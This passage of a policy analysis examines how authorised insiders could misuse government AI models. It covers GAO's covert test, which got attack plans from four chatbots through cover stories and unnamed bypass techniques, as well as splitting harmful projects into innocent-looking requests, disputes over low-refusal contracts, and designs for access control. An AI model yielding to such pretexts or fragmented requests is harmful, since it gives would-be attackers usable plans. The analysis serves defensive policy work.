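Some users think the restrictions are still too tight. The official who complained to Vincent about slow government systems also said "I can't build agents", even though in July a department task force had been training sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official probably meant agents that work across email and other software, since GenAI.mil still lacked those connections.

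If that reading is right, GenAI.mil still had a good deal of functional isolation in September 2026, which prevented the department from doing some useful work with it. The missing connections also make it harder for a malicious user to run an agent on an inbox, so adding them would reduce that protection.

The pressure to add connections is strong. Another official told Vincent that staff must put each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a speaker named Glassman presenting GenAI.mil as a partial answer to losing good staff through a resignation programme. Andrew Mapes, of the department's AI office, argued at the same event as Malpass that the military cannot take five to ten years to introduce something new. By September, according to Harper, Stanley was reconsidering how the department integrates agents into its work.

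Each new connection may be reasonable by itself. An agent that can read an inbox saves time, and one that can also send replies saves more. Functional isolation is therefore more likely to disappear through many small approvals than through one decision to abandon it, and it would be hard to identify which approval was the mistake.

### The cloud-only argument about autonomous weapons

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Department of War's classified networks. One condition was that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the models could not power fully autonomous weapons because the agreement covers only models in the cloud, and such weapons "would require edge deployment". Edge deployment means running a model on the device itself, such as a computer inside a drone.

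Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that an autonomous weapon has to make decisions in real time, and that if its model is in a distant data centre, an enemy can disable the weapon by cutting the connection. A reliable autonomous weapon must therefore carry its own model, which OpenAI is not providing.

The argument is fairly convincing for a drone that has lost contact with its operators, but much less so for one that is still connected. Anthropic rejected OpenAI's premise, according to reporting in The Atlantic quoted by Transformer, and the magazine's writer called the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to battlefield networks that include data centres. They may be able to operate without a connection, but armed forces will want to keep them connected because the most powerful models are in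 the cloud.

A cloud model can also shape an attack without a live link to the weapon. Transformer describes drones of a kind already used in Ukraine, in which a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer makes split-second judgements about what is a target, while other processing happens in the cloud. It also describes the Bumblebee, a drone that can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. If a language model in a data centre produced the list of targets, and an officer had a few seconds to approve each one, the model would largely decide whom to attack without being connected to the drone.

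Cloud-only deployment limits where the model runs, but the people and machines that act on its output can be anywhere. Their reliance on that output can be a problem even when no weapon is autonomous. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* interviews Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. The introduction to the interview describes the real risk as less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

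Besides the model's location, OpenAI points to the law, its contract, its own safety stack and its security-cleared staff as safeguards. But the contract is narrower than the public promise, because it prohibits the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and there is plenty of room to disagree about what is appropriate. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes should not weaken it. Outsiders can't fully check this because the contract is not public (University of Oxford, 2026).

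If the model stays in the cloud, an enemy who captures a drone does not get the model's weights, and an operator who loses confidence in the model can disconnect it. These are good reasons to prefer the cloud, but they don't support OpenAI's stronger claim that cloud deployment would not permit fully autonomous weapons.

### Carrying the answer away

Lampson's definition of confinement allows a program to communicate with its caller. When a government employee uses a model, the employee is the caller. A perfectly confined model would therefore still give a malicious insider its full answer. Whether that answer was then disclosed to others would depend more on the insider than on the design of the network.

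Physical security can help stop people from taking information out on paper. Cameras filmed Nathan Laatsch hiding his notes, for instance. Searches and phone bans also limit how much a person can take. These measures offer some protection for thousands of lines of code or a long table of coordinates, which hardly anyone can memorise. They protect advice much less, because the reason an experiment keeps failing, or the name of the one component in a power station that has no spare, might fit in a sentence that anyone could remember.

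An insider can also consult an isolated model repeatedly. A laboratory technician could try a procedure, return to the terminal the next day, describe what went wrong and ask for a correction. The model would not control any equipment, so functional isolation would hold, but the technician would carry instructions and results between the model and the laboratory. Although the technician would still need skill and materials, repeated troubleshooting could plausibly make a model more useful than a manual.

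Network isolation would not stop a saboteur whose target is on the same network as the model. The saboteur could read the model's advice in one window and type commands into another, all within the isolated network and without sending anything outside it.

Designers can't stop people from carrying answers out of an isolated network without making the model useless. An analyst does this when she reads a summary and then briefs a commander, and a mechanic does it when he looks up a repair before walking over to the aircraft. On the network, their use looks the same as that of a technician who leaves with a dangerous plan. Guarding against that technician requires other safeguards, such as restricting who can ask, limiting what the model will answer, or keeping a record that somebody reads.

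How much an isolated model adds to the danger from an insider depends on what that person could get from a public chatbot. It adds more if it can draw on classified documents, or if its operator has weakened its refusals because the network is closed.

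## How can an authorised user still get harmful output?

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as for help building a bomb. They usually back up these refusals with filters and classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users send to a model and what it produces. The refusals and these programs together make up the safety stack. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to produce output that its developer or operator meant to withhold. An insider has several advantages over a stranger at elicitation, mostly from having a real job in the organisation.

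### Requests that look like work

A bomb disposal technician has to know how people build bombs, and an analyst who defends a network has to know how malware spreads. An air force planner may need to rank targets for a strike. Such questions might justify a refusal if a member of the public asked them, but on a military network they are ordinary work. A malicious insider in one of these jobs can word a request exactly as an honest colleague would, and the text then gives no reason to treat them differently.

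The model also can't check why someone is asking. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a letter in which OpenAI restated its rule that its models should refuse when "the available context indicates illicit intent", even if they could give the same information in another context. But the user writes most of that context. Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, said that working out "the morals or the cause behind the question" is beyond the current technology (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO*, 2026).

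A smart card login doesn't show what a user plans to do with the model's answer, even if the agency gave the model the user's name and job title. An insider can also explain a harmful question by describing their real job, without having to invent one as a stranger would.

Sometimes an authorised user has no bad purpose when making a request but develops one later. Martin and Mercer reported that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so an engineer might ask a question in good faith and misuse the answer a year later. Refusing the original request would have been a mistake given what anyone, including the engineer, knew at the time.

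A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. If the safeguards judge each request separately, the model may help with every part, and the safeguards may never detect the project. Secret work probably makes this problem worse, because the need-to-know rule may forbid an engineer on a compartmented programme from explaining why they need a particular figure. Unexplained fragments of a larger task are therefore normal in such programmes, and a filter that treated them as suspicious would flag much of the staff.

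### The GAO test of public chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators working covertly got attack plans from all four of the public commercial chatbots they tested, according to a report GAO released on 18 November. They did not test GenAI.mil or any other government deployment, so the results are only indirect evidence about insiders.

US Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to examine the malicious use of commercial AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They then took the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO labelled the platforms A to D without disclosing which was which, so readers cannot use the results to rank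 the companies.

Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that the investigators posed as ordinary users. Brinsa, a consultant, adds that these invented users had limited knowledge of AI. The investigators began with prompts from existing research, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adapting to each platform's answers with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO had planned to abandon a test after 24 working hours without feasible information, but the investigators got it from every platform in less than 12.

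Two of the platforms gave information for building and detonating a bomb in a vehicle. The other two gave plans for attacking electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four suggested specific targets in a major US city. Three also suggested a time, though one of these gave only a season. GAO has not published the prompts or the technical details of the plans.

The investigators checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and by visiting some of the suggested sites. They did not build a device and could not safely verify every step. Some details were wrong. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged the information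 viable, meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans" based on it, though not necessarily that the attack would succeed.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test only once on each platform, so the results can't show how often such attempts would work. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but credits the platforms with assembling in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That time saving is an estimate, because none of the four tests measured how long a person would need without a chatbot. An attack also requires more than a plan, and ABC News notes that Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

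Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but some of these actions came when the investigators already had their plans. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

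In its reply to GAO, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or just under 1 per cent, fell short of its current policy. Walsh described a discussion with one company, possibly OpenAI, about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. That company counted about a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to redirect the user towards something less harmful.

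Brinsa takes the OpenAI figures to mean that nearly every answer was acceptable individually while the conversation as a whole was not. This is plausible, but the three substandard answers may also have contained most of the dangerous material, and GAO's redactions make it hard to tell. If the harm came mainly from those three answers, better refusals could fix it, but if it was spread across hundreds of acceptable ones, a safeguard would have to assess the whole conversation, which on a government network might look like ordinary work.

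All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. It also said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail.

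SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, gave GAO the reply most relevant to government use. The company said that it was working to improve safety and that it has separate moderation policies for registered US customers who pay. According to Brinsa, it treats them as lower risk than free or foreign users, and GAO's investigators had bought a Grok subscription. An agency that relaxes a model's refusals because its users are vetted makes a similar judgement. A background check is much better evidence of good character than a paid subscription, but in both cases the model's operator relies on a fact about the customer without knowing what the customer intends.

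The GAO results probably overstate how well refusals would stop insiders, because the investigators had to make up their cover stories, while an insider can offer a true one. They probably also err in the other direction, because the investigators risked only losing an account. A government employee who spends a day trying to get round refusals does so under their own name, on a system that may keep a record, and could lose their clearance or go to prison. These risks may deter many people, though less so if the model never refuses them.

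### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

Documents from the Department of War show interest in a model that seldom refuses. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype AI tools. The Intercept, an American news outlet, later sued for the paperwork under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, according to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

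The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" as one item of work. The contract defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify what kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

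There were good reasons to think this was the final text. The Intercept had asked the department for executed contracts only, excluding drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract.

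Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the department, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

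OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower than Evans's because it does not rule out that the phrase was in a contract that has since been replaced.

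The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February for work on classified networks doesn't resolve the matter. The released copy has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care. The contract text and the lawyer's reversal don't depend on that interpretation.

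OpenAI says the department proposed the clause, so the denials, if true, confirm that somebody at the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. Whether OpenAI supplied one can't be determined from the contract's wording, because a company could reject the phrase and still train its model to refuse less, or accept it and still have the model refuse the worst requests.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Her reading goes somewhat further than the text. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends on what people ask. If nearly all requests on a network are legitimate, a model could have a very low rate and still refuse to help make a nerve agent. But the clause, as The Intercept published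 it, made no exception for such requests, and a supplier that had to minimise the rate would have a reason to remove refusals wherever it could.

OpenAI says its tools support legitimate national security work but refuse uses that cross its published red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It has also promised to keep security-cleared safety and alignment researchers involved in the classified deployment. These researchers might notice if the model became too compliant, but OpenAI has not published refusal rates for the models it supplies for that deployment.

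### What Anthropic has said about its government models

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and listed as an improvement that they refuse less when dealing with classified information. Anthropic said Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models, but gave no refusal rates in the announcement.

The change has a reasonable purpose. A public model might treat a document marked Secret as a leak and refuse to summarise it, which would make the model useless to an analyst who handles such documents all day. Reading classified material is also different from explaining how to make a weapon, but the two can overlap because some classified documents are about how weapons work. A good summary of a secret assessment of a foreign chemical programme, for example, may have to repeat some dangerous chemistry.

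Anthropic has published exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. These allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. But a usage policy is an agreement with the customer and does not by itself make a model refuse prohibited requests. It is also unlikely to deter an authorised user who already intends to break the law.

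The contractual bans that Anthropic sought in its better-known dispute with the department have the same gap. The Intercept reports that Anthropic refused to let the military put its technology on classified networks without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal judge later overturned. Because the bans addressed what the department might choose to do as an institution, they may matter a great deal for abuse ordered by its leaders, but they would do almost nothing to stop a lone insider who wanted help with a bomb.

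### Should a government model refuse less?

The case for fewer refusals is strong, at least for some users. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. This is sensible for a public product, but ranking targets is a lawful part of some officers' work. People who defend networks have to study real malware, and biodefence laboratories have to think about how an attacker would use a pathogen. A model that refuses to discuss attacks can't help much with this work.

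Refusals also affect far more honest users than malicious ones, because there are so many more honest users. Suppose that 1,000 people on a network ask about explosives in a month and one of them is planning a crime. An accurate filter might stop 90 per cent of malicious requests and only 5 per cent of honest ones. It would still turn away about 50 people with legitimate questions for a 90 per cent chance of stopping the criminal. These numbers are invented, but with realistic ones the filter would probably still refuse many more honest users than malicious ones.

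Excessive refusals can weaken security as well as waste time. Some of those 50 people may take their question to a public chatbot, and others will learn to rephrase it until the model answers. If rephrasing becomes routine, a malicious user who does it will be harder to notice.

The main objection is that a setting chosen for the bomb technician also applies to everyone else who uses the same model. Most users of the Maven Smart System, for instance, presumably don't need advice on explosives or pathogens. Their clearances don't justify giving them that advice, because trusting someone with Secret information doesn't mean they should have an expert assistant for any project they like.

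GAO's test is evidence that refusals have some value, even though its investigators beat them on four leading products in less than 12 hours each. A defender of low refusal rates could cite those times to argue that an agency gives up little by relaxing refusals. But the prompts from earlier research failed on all four products, so the investigators had to keep trying and adapt. An impulsive or unskilled insider might stop at the first refusal, and a persistent one would produce a series of declined requests that somebody could investigate. With minimal refusals, the dangerous question and its answer would look like any other exchange in the log.

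Refusals are most useful for the few subjects where one mistake could kill thousands of people and hardly any users have a legitimate need. They are much less useful for reading classified reports or planning lawful strikes, where they mainly obstruct people doing their jobs. A single refusal rate for a whole network doesn't show that difference. An agency could instead keep the strictest refusals for everyone by default and lift them for particular roles, such as bomb technicians who need information about explosives.

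## Can dangerous abilities be opened only to those who need them?

Lifting a model's refusals only for bomb technicians would be a kind of access control, the practice of deciding who may use what. Agencies have long controlled access to documents, but they need separate rules for what a model will help with. A model with no secret files can still explain how to grow a pathogen because it learned biology from published research during training, so a clerk who can't open laboratory reports could still get expert help from it.

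*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking a model, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The paper places such questions in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who is asking and why.

Suppose a biodefence analyst and a logistics clerk type the same question into a government model. Only the analyst needs the answer for work, though the clerk is probably just curious. Because the wording is identical, the system has to use information about the user to decide whether to answer.

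### The same question from an analyst and a clerk

An agency could give the clerk and the analyst separate models, leaving detailed virology out of the training data for the clerk's model only. The analyst would get a full answer, while the clerk would get a poor one however he rephrased the question, because his model never learned the material. This is the most robust design, but each combination of abilities needs its own training run, which is too expensive for the largest models.

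*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper version called GRAM. It gives a model a small removable module for each sensitive subject. During training, it steers what the model learns from virology papers, for example, towards the virology module. The operator can then switch that module on for the analyst and off for the clerk. The researchers tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. With these four modules, the operator can choose among 16 combinations after a single training run.

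Switching a module off worked about as well as leaving the subject out of training. When the researchers tried to restore the missing ability by training the model further on a small sample of the removed subject, GRAM resisted about as well as a model that had never seen the data. A determined attacker with more data could probably recover some of the ability from either model.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when the training data was badly labelled, as real data often is. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text in the removed subject equally well, so a lower score means better removal. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60, still far from zero, while a model trained on filtered data scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models do well on any subject mostly because they have learned general language,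 and removal did improve as the models grew. But the largest had only 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and nobody has shown that the method works in the most capable models.

Some knowledge also has both ordinary and dangerous uses that no module can separate. If the clerk ships vaccines, he may need to know what heat does to a virus, and his model could be worse at answering that without the module.

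A simpler design keeps one model and lifts its refusals for named users or projects. The model would answer the analyst's question because her account is on a list, and refuse the clerk's. An agency can set this up and reverse it quickly. However, the model can still produce the answer, so the clerk might get it through persistence, as the GAO investigators did. Listing a project instead of a person is stricter, since the analyst would lose the permission when she moved to other work, but the system then has to identify which of her questions belong to the project.

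Wybitul proposes role-based classifiers, which check the model's answer instead. A classifier labels the answer by subject and risk, then checks whether the user has the required credential. Basic biology is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The analyst has that certificate and gets her answer, while the clerk gets a message explaining which certificate he lacks. When the classifier's confidence is low, the system could let the answer through but keep a fuller record.

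This design also makes it harder to get help with a dangerous project by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, because the system refuses grey-zone questions by default. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. That figure comes from general use of a commercial chatbot. The share would be far higher in a biodefence laboratory, though most people there would have the certificate.

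*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares two ways of running such checks. One gives only vetted users access to the more capable model, through a separate, secured connection. The other gives everyone access and checks permission only when someone tries to use a dangerous ability. The second method lets more people benefit from the better model, but it fails whenever the system doesn't detect the attempt.

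An agency can also put a time limit on any of these permissions. The analyst might get access for the six weeks of an outbreak investigation, and the clerk for one day if he had to help pack samples. Expiry dates would limit the build-up of access that Martin and Mercer found among known insiders. They would not prevent the analyst from misusing the access during the six weeks, or from misusing saved answers afterward.

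Finally, the system could hold an answer until a second person approves it. A fellow virologist could compare the analyst's question with her project in a minute or so. The warehouse clerk's supervisor could not judge the question, so a biologist would have to review it and would presumably ask why a clerk wanted to know. Such review is probably excessive for a question about surface proteins, which many textbooks discuss. If reviewers had to approve hundreds of questions like it, they would soon stop reading them. Requiring a second person's approval makes more sense for rare requests, such as detailed help with making a pathogen spread more easily.

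An analyst who intends harm would get her answer under all of these designs, unless the second reviewer became suspicious. Wybitul argues that attackers would need real credentials instead of clever prompting. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but an insider in the right job already has those credentials.

### How developers restrict their strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI now use several of these designs for commercial customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, to a limited number of organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. In June, however, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that block attempts to hack infrastructure and questions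 about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos received Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public and vetted laboratories therefore have different access mostly because of the safeguards around the model. Someone who defeats Fable's safeguards could reach much of what Mythos users have, which would not happen if Anthropic had trained two models with different knowledge. The safeguards can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months, then rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless questions through.

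Security teams apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
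| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can apply too. They must confirm that each test is "authorized in advance by someone with authority over the systems". This second-person approval covers the whole test, so nobody has to approve each answer. The programme lifts only cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply if a member of an approved red team asks about pathogens. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives a good reason to keep the subjects separate: changing a model's general functionality for cyber work can also increase risks in other areas, such as biology.

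Limiting the number of users matters a great deal. Suppose that one person in 10,000 (an invented rate) would seek a model's help with a mass attack. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would include about 170 such people, while a red team of 75 would have a less than 1 per cent chance of including even one. The red team would be more dangerous than 75 ordinary users because its members know how to use what the model gives them, but no plausible difference in skill would cancel out such a large reduction in the number of users.

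The Defense tier is looser. On Anthropic's Team plan, access applies to every user in the organisation, and administrators can't restrict it to some of them. If the analyst and the clerk worked for a company on that plan, both would have access.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier removes the filters around a general model for approved defenders, and its Red tier gives access to models OpenAI trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model under Blue completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0 per cent.

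Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another model to change that. An agency that loosens the filters for a role may therefore find that its experts still get refusals. If it gives them a specially trained model instead, it loses most of the protection that refusals gave and must rely almost entirely on controlling who gets an account.

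OpenAI checks the identity of applicants, monitors their use and requires individual users to sign in with a physical security key. At least once, OpenAI told users it had found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

The biology programmes address insiders more explicitly. OpenAI asks organisations that apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to promise that they review access periodically, divide up privileged duties and have a named person in charge of insider threats. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These requirements are sensible, but they rely on the customer's promises, and OpenAI can't tell from a form whether the named person has time to do the job.

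Some institutions can get more detailed answers on sensitive biology, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's models still block help with weaponisation. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for selected US government and allied teams with approved biodefence missions. If the analyst in the example worked on one of those teams, OpenAI would have approved her team's mission, but her employer would probably have chosen her.

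### The unauthorised access to Mythos

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

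The evidence that outsiders used the model is therefore strong. How they gained access is less certain, because the other outlets mostly repeat Bloomberg's account. According to that account, one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had legitimate access for that job. Fortune (2026) reports that the group then guessed where Mythos was located, with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. At the time, the trade publication VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the group had lost access.

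If the account is right, the group never applied to be one of Anthropic's trusted companies, so the selection process didn't fail. The contractor's access seems to have reached further than the job required, and the model's protection depended partly on few people knowing where to find it. Both are familiar weaknesses in ordinary computer security. An agency could make the same mistake by carefully approving a biodefence team and then giving a maintenance contractor a login that opens the same model.

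The source told Bloomberg that the group had not used Mythos for hacking. This is only partly reassuring. The source knew the group, and Mythos was restricted because of what a single user could do with it.

### Warheads, pathogens and the two-person rule

The US armed forces control access to nuclear weapons by vetting people, evaluating them continuously and requiring them to work in pairs. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, a responsible officer reviews a candidate's background investigation, medical history and personnel file before certifying them for nuclear duties. Supervisors and colleagues must then report signs of trouble, such as drug use or erratic behaviour, and the officer can suspend someone immediately. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if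 the other does something wrong.

In the late 1970s the programme covered well over 100,000 people, and the armed forces removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly one in 25. By 1990 it covered about 66,000 and removed just under 2,000. Most of those removed were not plotting anything, and drug abuse was a common reason for removal. But all of them had passed the initial checks, which suggests that a single background check can miss a lot or that people can change a lot after it.

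The controls on dangerous pathogens are similar but weaker. In the United States, the FBI screens everyone who will handle pathogens and toxins on a federal list. After the anthrax letters, the government added a suitability assessment and ongoing monitoring for people who work with the most dangerous ones. The federal rules do not generally require a second person in the room.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) studied cases from nuclear plants, armies, banks and intelligence agencies in which such protections failed. They found that organisations trust background checks too much. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

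Continuous evaluation can fail even when colleagues notice warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and he was about to transfer to another base, so his superiors kept writing good reviews. Two offices of a terrorism task force each thought the other was monitoring his emails to an extremist. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand.

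Requiring a second person helps less than the odds for a random pair would suggest, because conspirators choose each other. If one person in 1,000 is dangerous, both members of a randomly chosen pair will be dangerous about once in a million times. But groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan discuss. Two honest people can also be coerced. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together, and took £26 million.

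Reviewers can also stop paying attention. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards grew tired of checking them. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences and spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. A biologist who has to approve every question about viruses would also be tempted to stop paying attention.

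Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their cases can't show how often these protections work. They don't recommend abandoning any of the protections, and they advise managers to use several layers and test them realistically. For a language model, a realistic test might have a trusted employee try to get a dangerous answer approved by giving a false reason, without warning the reviewers.

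The comparison with warheads no longer holds once the model has answered. Two people can watch a warhead for as long as it exists, and if somebody takes it, others can see that it is missing. A second person who approves an answer can't keep watch over it once the user has memorized it, and revoking the user's access doesn't erase that memory. The analyst could repeat the answer to the clerk that evening, and the system would still show that only she had received it.

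Pathogens are an intermediate case. A thief needs only a tiny sample to grow more, so the laboratory's stock may still look complete after a theft. This is one reason laboratories are so careful about who may enter. But keeping the sample alive takes equipment and skill that copying a paragraph does not.

Withdrawing access can still limit harm when a user needs continuing help, such as a technician whose procedure keeps failing or someone adapting an attack tool to a system whose defenders keep repairing it. If their permission expires, or is revoked because a colleague becomes suspicious, they keep the answers they already have but get no more. When a single sentence is dangerous, access control can only prevent harm before the first answer.

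## How can a system keep users from information they are not cleared for?

Language models make it harder for agencies to keep users from documents they aren't cleared to see. An agency can lock a file and record who opens it, but a model that reads the file for one user can later repeat its contents, in different words, to someone else.

Instructing the model not to reveal anything above a user's clearance would be unreliable. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, evaluated more than 100 models at an engineering contractor in Alabama and found that all of them had failures in following instructions. They add that a model lacks information about whether the text it is handling is public or classified. It is safer to use ordinary software outside the model to control which documents the model can read for each user, because no prompt can extract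 a secret that the model has never read. Some researchers instead try to train permissions into the model itself.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

In work for the US Air Force in the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules for protecting classified information on computers. Every user, program and document has a label with a level and a set of compartments. A document labeled Secret, {A, B} is open only to people with at least a Secret clearance and access to both compartments.

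The rules depend on comparing two labels. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, a security framework for AI assistants, defines the comparison like this. Label *a* dominates label *b* if

level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*) and compartments(*b*) ⊆ compartments(*a*)

The second condition means that *a* includes every compartment in *b*. Bell and LaPadula's two rules are then:

- **No reading up.** A user may read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's label.
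- **No writing down.** A user or program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the label of the user or program.

Under the first rule, a general with a Top Secret clearance can't read a Secret document in compartment A without access to that compartment. The second rule stops a program that has read a Secret file from copying the contents into an unclassified folder, whether the program does so by mistake or because someone has tampered with it.

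These rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. Someone with a low clearance may write to a higher-level file they can't read, and could fill it with false information. Metere mentions a separate set of rules, Biba, that protects accuracy by reversing the two directions.

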